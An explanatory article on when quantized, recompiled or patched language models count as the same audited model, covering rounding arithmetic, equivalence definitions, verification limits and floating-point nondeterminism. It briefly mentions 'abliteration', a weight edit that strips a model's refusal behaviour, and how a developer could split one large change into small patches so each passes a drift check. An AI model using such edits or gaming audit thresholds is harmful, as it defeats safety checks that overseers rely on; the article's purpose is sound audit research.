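# When quantized, recompiled or patched models count as the same model

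## What changes when a model is quantized, recompiled or patched?

Quantization, recompilation and patching alter an AI model after its developer has finished training it. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers, or computing with them, at lower precision, so that it needs less memory and usually runs faster. Recompiling it means running the same numbers through different low-level code, often on a different chip. Patching it means making a small deliberate change to the model itself, such as a short round of extra training. All three are routine, so the model people use is often not quite the one that anyone evaluated. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies of the evaluated model, often made by a third party with a single command.

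Whether an evaluation of the original model holds for a quantized, recompiled or patched copy depends partly on which parts the alteration changed, so this section begins with the parts of a model.

### From weights to text

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes new text one token at a time. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies that list by large tables of numbers, called weights. It then passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights at one moment.

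At the end of each pass the program has one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability that the model assigns to it as the next token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest logit. Sampled decoding draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the input for the next pass, so one changed token early in a reply can change everything after it.

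The decision margin is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 0.03, no other token is likely, and a small change raises the logit of "Sure" by 0.04. Greedy decoding then switches from always picking "Sorry" to always picking "Sure". With sampled decoding, the chance of "Sure" rises only from 49.3 to 50.2 per cent.

### Audits, hashes and commitments

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) defines an audit, for AI systems, roughly as a structured check of an entity's past or present behaviour against standards fixed in advance. With a language model, the technical part mostly consists of running it on a set of prompts and counting, for instance, how many harmful requests it refuses or how many exam questions it gets right. These counts depend on the whole set-up, not only on the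 weights. Kaya's measurements, for example, used greedy decoding and cut every reply off at 128 tokens. For one of the models, Kaya also had to fix the date in the template that wraps each prompt so that runs on different days would be comparable.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently under test than in use. An AI model in use can also differ from the one that was tested even when nobody intends to deceive, for instance because someone needed a smaller file.

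An auditor can record which checkpoint an audit covered by writing down its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. A published hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the exact data so that nobody can later swap it for other data. Some commitment schemes also keep the data secret and let its owner use zero-knowledge proofs to prove things about it without revealing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues want to use such proofs to show, for instance, that an approved model produced a given output.

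A hash identifies only the exact bytes in a file. If a single bit of a checkpoint changes, the new hash looks as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash would. Saving the same weights in a different order also changes the hash.

### Quantization

Developers commonly keep weights in bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so a 4-bit file needs some way to make sixteen values go a long way. The simplest recipe, round-to-nearest, takes a group of neighbouring weights, finds the largest in magnitude and divides it by 7, the largest positive whole number that a signed 4-bit integer can hold. The result is the scale $s$. Each weight $w$ then becomes a small integer $q$, and the program recovers an approximate weight $\hat w$ when it needs one:

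$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat w = s\,q$$

Take four weights, 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.70. The largest magnitude is 0.70, so the scale is 0.1.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.70 | −0.34 |
| Stored integer | 4 | −1 | 1 | −7 | |
| Recovered weight | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.30 |
| Rounding error | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.04 |

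The sum is what these weights would contribute if every input were 1. It has moved by 0.04, which would be enough to reverse the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" above if the change reached the logit at full size. The error differs with other inputs. If the first input is −1 and the rest stay at 1, the rounding errors stop cancelling and the total is off by 0.08. The rounding errors in the weights are the same every time the build runs, and only their effect varies with the prompt.

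Group size matters because all the weights in a group share one scale. If a fifth weight of 7.0 is added to the group, the scale becomes 1.0, and the first three weights all round to zero and the fourth to −1. Smaller groups limit this damage to fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale, which takes up space. The format Kaya used by default stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, so its "4-bit" weights actually take up 4.5 bits each. With groups of 32, they take up 5.

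The names that turn up in the evidence are confusing partly because they name different kinds of thing.

| Name | Kind of thing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | Number format | 16-bit floating point, the usual starting point |
| FP8 | Number format | 8-bit floating point |
| INT8 | Number format | 8-bit integers, with scales kept separately |
| NF4 | Number format | Sixteen levels packed more densely near zero, where most weights lie |
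| MXFP4 | Number format with its scaling rule | 4-bit floating point; 32 values share one power-of-two scale |
| AWQ | Rounding method | Uses sample text to find the weights that meet large activations, and rescales them so that rounding hurts them less |
| GPTQ | Rounding method | Rounds a layer column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for each error |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | File format and recipe | GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers; Q4_K_M is one of its roughly 4-bit recipes |

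The format changes both the direction and the size of the error. MXFP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, times the shared scale. *LongLive-2.0* (2026), a paper on video generation, calls this set "extremely coarse". Under the standard rule, the four example weights get a scale of 0.125 and become 0.375, −0.125, 0.0625 and −0.75. Their sum is now −0.4375, nearly 0.1 lower than the original, whereas the integer format raised it by 0.04. A product page could truthfully describe either result as the 4-bit version.

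Models quantized to the same format can also differ because of the rounding method. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) describes a GPTQ set-up in which round-to-nearest first fixes all the scales, and GPTQ then chooses only which of the permitted values each weight takes. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ builds in exactly the same format as the default 4-bit build, with the same bits per weight but different integers in the file. One GPTQ build, of the small model Qwen2.5-3B, was so broken that Kaya excluded it from the analysis, while the AWQ build of the same model was sound.

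A "4-bit" model usually stores some of its weights at a different precision. The experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used two public 4-bit checkpoints of very large models. In the DeepSeek-V3 checkpoint, AWQ rounds weights in groups of 128 with an offset, and one attention component stays at 16 bits. In the Kimi K2 checkpoint, only the "routed experts" (interchangeable blocks, of which the model uses a few for each token) have 4-bit weights, and all of the attention weights stay at 16 bits. It is therefore safest to refer to a build, meaning one quantized file made with one method, one setting and one version of the tool.

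All of this concerns weights. In a weight-only format such as W4A16, the program expands the 4-bit weights and multiplies them by 16-bit activations. A weight-and-activation format such as W8A8 rounds both sides. If $A$ holds the 8-bit activations and $W$ the 8-bit weights, with scales $s_a$ (one per token) and $s_w$ (one per output channel), the layer computes

$$Y = (A W^\top)\cdot s_a s_w$$

and then rounds $Y$ to bf16. The weights and their scales sit in the checkpoint, but the activations exist only while the model runs, and so does their rounding error. The same goes for the model's working memory of earlier tokens, the KV cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that keeping the main part of this cache in 4 bits nearly halves its size compared with the previous model's 8-bit cache. DeepSeek trained the model to cope with that. An operator who turns on cache rounding for a model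 without such training also has a quantized variant, and its checkpoint may be byte for byte the audited one.

### Recompiling

The program that runs a checkpoint relies on kernels, low-level routines that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a given chip. The kernels can change while the checkpoint file stays the same. An operator may move to a new chip or update the serving software. The compiler may fuse two operations into one kernel, which can skip an intermediate rounding, or swap a function for a quicker approximation. The engineers behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 turn such "fast-math" shortcuts off by default (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A busy server also processes many users' requests together in a batch, and may split up the arithmetic differently depending on the batch's size. To keep each token's output the same to the last bit wherever it sat in a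 batch, DeepSeek had to replace NVIDIA's standard matrix library.

Computers round as they calculate, so a different sequence of steps can give slightly different results. The serving program vLLM, for example, has two kernels for INT8 layers, CUTLASS and Triton, and picks one based on the hardware and some rules of thumb. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, ran both on an INT8 checkpoint of Qwen3-1.7B. The two kernels gave bit-identical results at only 8 of its 196 linear layers. Both kernels sum the integer products exactly, so the differences come entirely from the last step, where each kernel applies the scales and rounds to bf16.

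### Patching

The simplest patch is a short fine-tune, in which the developer resumes training on new examples and saves a new checkpoint. Most of the weights in the new checkpoint may differ slightly from the originals.

A low-rank adapter is more economical. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$ (not the activations of the earlier formula), which are the only parts that training adjusts:

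$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The operator can keep the adapter as a separate file that the program applies at run time, or add $BA$ to $W$ once and save the result. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) mentions both options for its own low-rank correction. Adapters also work on top of quantized weights, and LongLive-2.0 cites this combination as an efficient way to fine-tune.

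In a direct edit, someone calculates a change to particular matrices and writes it in without further training. One such edit, "abliteration", removes the single internal direction that mediates refusal in a model. Kaya used it to get compliant openings for harmful requests that the unedited models would mostly have refused.

The order of patching and quantizing matters, as the four weights show. Suppose a patch adds 0.02 to each of the first three, which raises the sum of all four from −0.34 to −0.28 at full precision. If the operator merges the patch and then quantizes, the weights 0.44, −0.11, 0.09 and −0.70 round to the same four integers as before, so the patch has no effect. If the operator quantizes first and applies the patch from a separate 16-bit file, the patch keeps its full effect and the sum is −0.24. Rounding can also magnify a slightly larger patch. Adding 0.04 to the first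 weight brings it to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, so the recovered weight rises by 0.1.

### What each change affects

The table below distinguishes the file, the ideal mathematical function and the computed output. The ideal mathematical function is what the weights would compute if all arithmetic during the run were exact. The computed output is what an actual machine returns.

| Change | Does the file change? | Does the ideal mathematical function change? | Does the computed output change? |
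|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing | Yes for weights; not necessarily when only activations or the cache are at lower precision | Yes for weights, unless every weight already sits on a permitted value; no for activations or the cache | Almost always in the logits, and sometimes in the chosen token |
| Recompiling | No | No | Often in the last digits of the logits, and occasionally in the chosen token |
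| Patching | Yes for a fine-tune, a merged adapter or a direct edit; a separate adapter adds a second file and leaves the first alone | Yes, on purpose | Yes on the prompts that the patch aims at, and possibly on others |

Which column matters depends on what one takes "the same model" to mean.

### When the low-precision file is the original

For several recent models, the low-precision file should be treated as the reference model, the exact version that the auditor examined, and any high-precision file as a variant of it, rather than the other way round. Their developers used quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded numbers while the gradients, which are the training signal, stay at high precision (*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, 2026). The weights therefore settle at values that still work after rounding.

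OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b*, the page that accompanies the larger model, states that OpenAI post-trained both models with their expert weights in MXFP4 and ran all its evaluations with that quantization. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), those weights make up more than 90 per cent of the parameters, and the larger model's checkpoint takes up 60.8 GiB. It would take up about 218 GiB if all its parameters were stored at 16 bits.

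Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, explains in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that models which reason at length often lose a good deal of performance under ordinary quantization. It therefore trained this model for INT4 expert weights and reported every benchmark at that precision. Users who want a bf16 copy have to unpack the INT4 file, so the bf16 file is a variant of the INT4 original. The copy is several times larger but contains no more information, since its expert weights still take only the values that the 4-bit format allowed. Moonshot also used quantization-aware training for the 2026 successor, and *Kimi K3* lists its weights as MXFP4 and its activations as MXFP8.

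People also quantize models whose weights are already in low precision. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) converts the experts in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from FP4 to a mixture of 2, 3 and 4 bits so that the model can run on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. To choose the bit widths, the project ran real layers with the original and the converted experts and compared the results layer by layer, so the baseline for measuring damage was itself a 4-bit model.

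### A running case

The example from here on is an imaginary model that starts out in the usual bf16 format. An auditor runs the bf16 checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts, reports how often it refuses harmful requests, and records the file's hash. The developer then ships a 4-bit build of the model, quantized in groups of 64 weights. A few months later, the hosting company moves it to a newer chip with different kernels. Finally, a customer trains a small low-rank adapter to give the replies a house style, and the host loads it alongside the 4-bit weights.

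Someone who tracks this model by its hashes would find a mismatch after quantization, because the 4-bit file shares almost no bytes with the audited one. After recompilation the files would still match, though some of the replies may differ. After the patch the 4-bit file would still match, but the model would also include an adapter file that no auditor has seen.

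## What can "the same model" mean?

A matching hash shows that two checkpoint files are identical, but this test is often too strict. A user who wants the same answers doesn't care how the weights are ordered on disk, and a company that licenses a model may count a heavily fine-tuned copy as the same product. At least eight definitions are possible, listed below roughly from strictest to loosest.

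In the formulas, $f(x)$ is the list of logits that the reference model's ideal mathematical function gives for a prompt $x$, and $\tilde f(x)$ is the list that an actual machine computes. A prime marks the variant. $X$ is the set of prompts on which the variant and the reference model have to agree.

| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identical weight files | Every bit of the two checkpoints agrees |
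| Identical output bits | $\tilde f(x) = \tilde f'(x)$, bit for bit, for all $x \in X$ |
| Same real-valued function | $f(x) = f'(x)$ for all $x$ |
| ε-equivalence | $\lVert f(x) - f'(x) \rVert < \varepsilon$ for all $x \in X$ |
| Top-1 equivalence | $\arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i f'_i(x)$ for all $x \in X$ |
| Equal output distributions | $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for all replies $y$ and all $x \in X$ |
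| Equal rates of named behaviours | $r_b = r'_b$, where $r_b$ is the average of $b(x,y)$ over prompts and replies |
| Common descent | Both models derive from one checkpoint |

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of differences as a single number. The examples below use the largest absolute difference. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that output quantities and top-1 equivalence for classifiers. A language model with greedy decoding is like a classifier, while one with sampled decoding is more like a network that outputs quantities.

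$P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions over whole replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines equality between $P$ and $Q$ relative to a task, which fixes how often each prompt comes up, how long a reply may be and which decoding settings both models use. In the row on rates, $b(x,y)$ is 1 if the reply $y$ shows the behaviour, such as a refusal, and 0 otherwise.

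The ranking is only rough. With ordinary sampling, equal distributions imply the same top token at every step, so $P = Q$ is stricter than top-1 equivalence, even though top-1 equivalence ranks above it in the table. Identical files rank highest but guarantee little about the output.

### Where the definitions come apart

A tiny network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ might have two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and output $2h_1 + 5h_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If someone stores the neurons in the opposite order and moves the 2 and the 5 with them, the file is different but computes the same function. A layer of 50 different neurons has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ such orderings, nearly all of which would give the checkpoint a different hash. In a large layer, the new order may also change the last digits of the output.

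Another rewrite changes the file but keeps even the output bits the same, so nobody using the model could tell. Doubling the weights that feed $h_1$ doubles $h_1$, and reducing its outgoing weight from 2 to 1 cancels this exactly. In floating point, doubling a number only changes its exponent, so rounding happens as before unless some number becomes too large or too small for the format.

Ordinary software routinely makes changes of this kind. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares the Transformers library with vLLM. For GPT-2, one program stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped relative to the other. A hash of the weights in memory would differ between the two programs, even though both hold the same matrix.

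The opposite case, one file with several behaviours, matters more for audits. Chen's two kernels, for example, produce different output bits from identical files. Software bugs can also make identical files compute different real-valued functions. The early Qwen models rescale their attention scores when the input is very long, and Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM had left this step out. On inputs long enough to need the step, vLLM computed a different function from the same weights. An auditor who used only short prompts could not have noticed, because the missing step did not affect them. Strictly speaking, a real-valued function therefore belongs to a checkpoint together with the program that runs it, and recompiling preserves that function only if the new program is correct.

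Two different files can also produce the same quantized file, because quantization rounds nearby weights to the same value. With the scale of 0.1 from the earlier four-weight example, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes the integer 4, and bf16 has 51 values in that interval. This is why the patch that added 0.02 to three of the weights vanished. It is also why you can't tell from a 4-bit file alone which 16-bit file it came from. Two developers with slightly different originals could publish the same build, and each could truthfully call it a quantized copy of their own model.

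The definitions based on outputs can also disagree about whether two models are the same. In the earlier example, "Sorry" led "Sure" by 0.03 and a change of 0.04 reversed the order. The two versions are ε-equivalent on that prompt for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but they are not top-1 equivalent. With the same ε, two models that give "Sorry" leads of 0.03 and 2.2 are top-1 equivalent but not ε-equivalent. Both pick "Sorry" under greedy decoding, but under sampled decoding the first starts with "Sorry" about 51 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Gao and colleagues criticise audits that use greedy decoding for this reason, since users often sample. The choice between logits and probabilities also matters, because adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so $P = Q$ still holds although the logits are 5 apart. Anyone who states an ε should therefore also state which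 of the two it applies to.

ε-equivalence implies top-1 equivalence on inputs where the reference model's decision margin is at least $2\varepsilon$. Each logit changes by less than ε, so the gap between the top logit and any other shrinks by less than $2\varepsilon$. The same factor of two appears in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), which carries robustness results from a pruned network (one with some weights or neurons removed) over to the original.

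Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, build a definition on a similar idea. They require the same top output only on inputs for which the reference network gives some output a probability of at least $\delta$. On those inputs the decision margin is at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is about 2.2 for $\delta = 0.9$. Combined with the factor of two, this means that if none of the variant's logits moves by more than 1.09, the variant cannot change any top token to which the reference gave at least 90 per cent. The price is that the definition permits any change at all where the reference was unsure. For a model that hesitates between "Sorry" and "Sure", those could be exactly the prompts that an auditor cares about.

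*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes ε-equivalence differently, by requiring it only on a share γ of the inputs. They argue that the strict definition fails a compressed network for a single bad input, however rare, and cannot distinguish a network that strays on 0.5 per cent of inputs from one that strays on 10 per cent. They measure the share by volume, so every part of the input space counts equally. This makes some sense when the input is a handful of sensor readings, but it would make little sense for a language model, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a variant could go wrong on every sentence that anyone has ever typed and still pass. For a language model, γ would have to be a share of the prompts that people actually send.

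Equal refusal rates can also hide differences in which prompts each model refuses. Suppose an auditor uses 100 harmful prompts. The reference model complies with the first ten and the variant with the next ten. Both refuse 90 per cent, so the shift is zero, but the churn is 20 per cent because the models respond differently to 20 prompts. If the ten new failures concern weapons and the old ones concerned swear words, few people would call the two models equally safe.

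Common descent doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Kaya's abliterated models, which were modified to stop refusing harmful requests, descend directly from models that refuse them. Descent also becomes ambiguous when a developer averages the weights of two models, since the result has two parents.

### Small differences add up

Some of these definitions are transitive: if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. This holds for identical files, for identical output bits and for the other definitions that demand exact equality. It fails as soon as there is a tolerance. If A and B differ by less than ε, and so do B and C, all that follows is that A and C differ by less than $2\varepsilon$. For a chain of $n$ changes,

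$$\lVert f_0(x) - f_n(x) \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert f_{k-1}(x) - f_k(x) \rVert \;<\; n\varepsilon$$

Suppose an audited model refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts, and its developer accepts a new version if that rate shifts by no more than 2 points. Ten patches then each lower the rate by 1 point. If the developer compares each version with the previous one, all ten pass, though the third would fail if compared with the audited model. The tenth version refuses 85 per cent of harmful prompts, so it complies with three times as many as the audited model did.

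Ten points is the worst case. If each patch were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 1 point, the total change after ten patches would typically be about 3 points, because the typical total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. But developers don't patch at random. If customers keep complaining that a model refuses too much, successive patches will move the rate in the same direction. A developer who knows the rule could also deliberately split one large change into several small ones.

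Churn adds up in the same way. Ten patches that each change the outcome on 1 per cent of prompts can together change it on up to 10 per cent, even if the overall rate stays the same. Under the definition from Li and colleagues, two steps that each allow exceptions on 1 per cent of inputs together allow them on 2 per cent, and allow twice the ε on the rest. The confidence-based definition isn't transitive either, because the first variant may keep the reference model's top token but with much lower confidence, and the definition then allows the second variant to change it.

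The choice of scale can make this worse than it looks. Gao and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions with a statistic that they say obeys the inequality above. But their formula defines a squared distance, and only its square root obeys the inequality. Ten equal steps in one direction can therefore multiply the statistic by a hundred. An operator who sees 0.001 at each of ten updates might assume that the total can't exceed 0.01, when it could be as high as 0.1.

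The obvious remedy is to compare every new version with the audited one. The operator must then keep the audited model runnable, or at least keep a record of its outputs on a fixed set of prompts. In the running example, the bf16 checkpoint would have to stay available after the host moved to its new chip and the customer added an adapter. Where that is impractical, the operator can keep a running total of the shifts and stop when it reaches the limit. Adding up their absolute sizes is safe but strict, because shifts that cancel each other out still count toward the limit.

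Comparing with the previous version is still useful. If refusals drop by 4 points between the audited model and the patched one, the operator needs the intermediate comparisons to find out whether the 4-bit build, the kernels or the adapter caused the drop. These comparisons can also reveal two large changes that cancel out. They don't justify moving the reference point, but a new audit can, because it examines the new version directly instead of relying on its resemblance to the old one.

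### What can anyone prove?

Checking two language models for ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence on a fixed list of prompts is easy, since one can run both and compare the outputs. But there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ different ten-token prompts. A guarantee for all prompts therefore needs a proof. Researchers in equivalence verification, a branch of computer science, try to supply such proofs for neural networks.

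Teuber and colleagues (2021) proved that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Proving equivalence means proving that no violation exists, which makes it coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for showing that a problem has no solution.

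Their proof starts from the older problem of deciding whether any permitted input to a single network leads to an output that meets certain linear conditions, such as being unsafe. Earlier researchers had shown that this problem is NP-complete. The proof converts each case of it into a question about two networks, the original and a copy with an extra part that encodes the conditions. The two networks' outputs differ by at least ε for some permitted input exactly when the original network can produce an output that meets the conditions from a permitted input. A quick general method for finding violations would therefore also solve the older problem quickly. For top-1 equivalence, the question stayed open until Teuber and colleagues (2024) proved the same result. They first had to show that the single-network problem remains NP-complete when all its conditions are strict inequalities.

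ReLUs make verification difficult. Each one is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and returns zero. For any fixed on-off pattern, the network is a linear function and is routine to check. But a network with 250 hidden neurons has up to $2^{250}$ patterns, or about $10^{75}$, and the verifier may have to rule out a violation in every pattern that can occur.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a model and its quantized copy are far from the worst case because their weights are so similar. Differential verification exploits this by tracking the difference between the two networks instead of tracking each network separately. If the layers have weights $W$ and $W'$ and receive inputs $h$ and $h'$, then

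$$Wh - W'h' = W(h - h') + (W - W')h'$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by the changed weights at the current layer. For example, suppose a weight of 0.42 is rounded to 0.40 and its input lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds the two products separately gets ranges of −0.42 to 0.42 and −0.40 to 0.40, which allow a difference of up to 0.82. Tracking the difference directly reduces that bound to 0.02.

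Teuber and colleagues (2024) tested VeryDiff, their tool for checking whether two networks are equivalent, on 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 250 hidden neurons, and they compared these networks with copies that had 5 to 30 per cent of their neurons removed. Of 306 questions about ε-equivalence with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, VeryDiff proved 150 and found counterexamples for 153. On a network with 200 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits, it settled 414 of 701 questions within the limit of two minutes per question, mostly with proofs. Each of these 701 questions covered only a small region around one image, in which either every pixel could change slightly or a couple of dozen pixels could change freely.

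Top-1 equivalence was the harder property to prove for similar networks, because tracking the difference between them did not help and even slowed the tool down. A bound on how far the logits move helps little when the top two are nearly tied. The same paper adds that a proof over large parts of the input space is usually impossible because pruning changes some of the decisions. It proposes the confidence-based definition to address this problem.

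The networks remain tiny by the standards of language models. Before the 2021 paper, one general method had handled a pair of networks with 84 ReLUs in total. The largest networks used in the VeryDiff work had three layers of 1,024 hidden neurons, or roughly three million weights. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) searches for the fewest bits per layer that keep the top output unchanged, on networks of up to 300 ReLUs. It alternates between a search program that proposes bit widths and a verifier that looks for an input on which the quantized network chooses differently. The next proposal must handle every input found so far correctly. Newer work has not changed the scale much. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses ACAS Xu and small image classifiers, and it compares two runs of one network rather than two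 networks.

A proof about the original model can sometimes be reused for a modified version. *MUC-G4* (2025) reports that parts of a proof often remain valid after quantization, apparently because most ReLUs stay on or off as before. These parts hold up less well after pruning.

A proof that two networks are equivalent may not hold when they run on real hardware, because the usual tools assume exact real-number arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that no available equivalence tool has a principled argument that its proofs hold under floating-point rounding. They left quantized networks out of their evaluation for this reason, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such tools on quantized models. The alternative is to verify the actual code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this with existing software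 verifiers, which solved less than 10% of the problems that contained whole networks, a smaller share than for the other problems.

Recompilation is a more promising case, because the weights stay the same. Emerge, the tool from Zhan and colleagues, tries to match the two programs' operations step by step. It first pairs the inputs and weights. If two operations are the same and their inputs match, their outputs must match too. Where the programs differ, for instance because one fuses several operations into a single kernel, Emerge generates a rule that would make the two sides equal and then checks it. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies the same general technique to models that run on one machine or across several.

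Emerge can handle real language models because it doesn't have to search the space of prompts. It took 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and just under six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion. However, its result is only partly a proof. A solver can prove the rules about rearranging data, but Emerge tests fused kernels on random inputs and, by default, looks for candidate matches with a tolerance of 0.01. It also missed 3 of 13 known bugs, two of them because the test inputs never reached the faulty branch of the code.

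Nobody can currently prove ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence over all prompts for a quantized or patched language model. Claims that such a variant behaves like the original are based on samples, whether the evidence is a statistical test of $P = Q$ or a comparison of refusal rates.

### Choosing a definition

No single definition of "the same model" suits every purpose. A claim that a variant is the same "to within 2 points" is incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour, the prompts, the decoding settings and the reference version.

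| Definition | Good for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weight files | Detecting any alteration of the stored weights | The program, the chip, the settings and any separate adapter; it also flags harmless reordering |
| Identical output bits | Replaying a run to check what a provider computed | Prompts that nobody replayed; it also flags harmless last-digit differences |
| Same real-valued function | Checking that a new program or compiler is correct | Rounding while the model runs |
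| ε-equivalence | Networks that output quantities; language models with wide decision margins | Whether a small difference changes a decision |
| Top-1 equivalence | Classifiers and greedy decoding | The probabilities, and so most of what matters under sampling |
| Equal output distributions | Models that people sample from, including ones whose weights they can't see | How much a difference matters; even a short fine-tune breaks exact equality |
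| Equal rates of named behaviours | The figures that audits usually report | Which prompts changed, and any behaviour that nobody thought to name |
| Common descent | Licences, and tracing a fault back to a parent model | Behaviour |

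## Can the same weights always give the same output?

The same weights can always give the same output, but only if the operator fixes the order in which the computer does the arithmetic, and ordinary serving software doesn't do this. The order can change with the chip, the kernel, and even how many other people are using the server.

### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a limited number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after nearly every operation. Single precision, or FP32, keeps 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), but $2^{24}+1$ rounds back down to $2^{24}$. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order:

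$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

Both calculations follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In the one on the left, the 1 vanishes before the subtraction takes place.

In bf16, which keeps only eight significant bits, the order of addition can change the result for much more ordinary numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If a program adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. FP32 gives the same answer in either order.

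A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single activation. To save time, a GPU splits such a sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and combines the partial sums. The number of pieces depends on the kernel and the chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied a common rule meant to keep all of a chip's processors busy. On three NVIDIA GPUs, the rule split the same layer's sums into 2 pieces (A100), 8 pieces (L40S) and 16 pieces (H100).

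### From a rounding difference to a different reply

These differences pass through the layers to the logits, where most don't change the output. Cooper and colleagues found that the median decision margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But about 1 per cent of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and moving a bf16 model to a different GPU typically changed the margin by 0.063.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how quickly two replies part ways. Near a tie, the share of tokens with a margin below $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, where Cooper and colleagues measured $\rho$ at 0.06 to 0.17. With $\rho = 0.1$, about 0.63 per cent of tokens have a margin that a change of 0.063 could reverse. Half of the changes go the other way and widen the gap, so the chance $p$ that any one token switches is about 0.3 per cent. The chance that a reply of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is

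$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

which is 27 per cent for 100 tokens and 96 per cent for 1,000. A fuller version of this calculation, using all the measured changes, typically overestimated the actual share of changed replies by a factor of about 1.5.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a switch. In one run, a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and from there the two runs continued different sentences. The lead that "know" lost was 0.125 in logits. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so moving one logit of that size by a single step would be enough to erase it.

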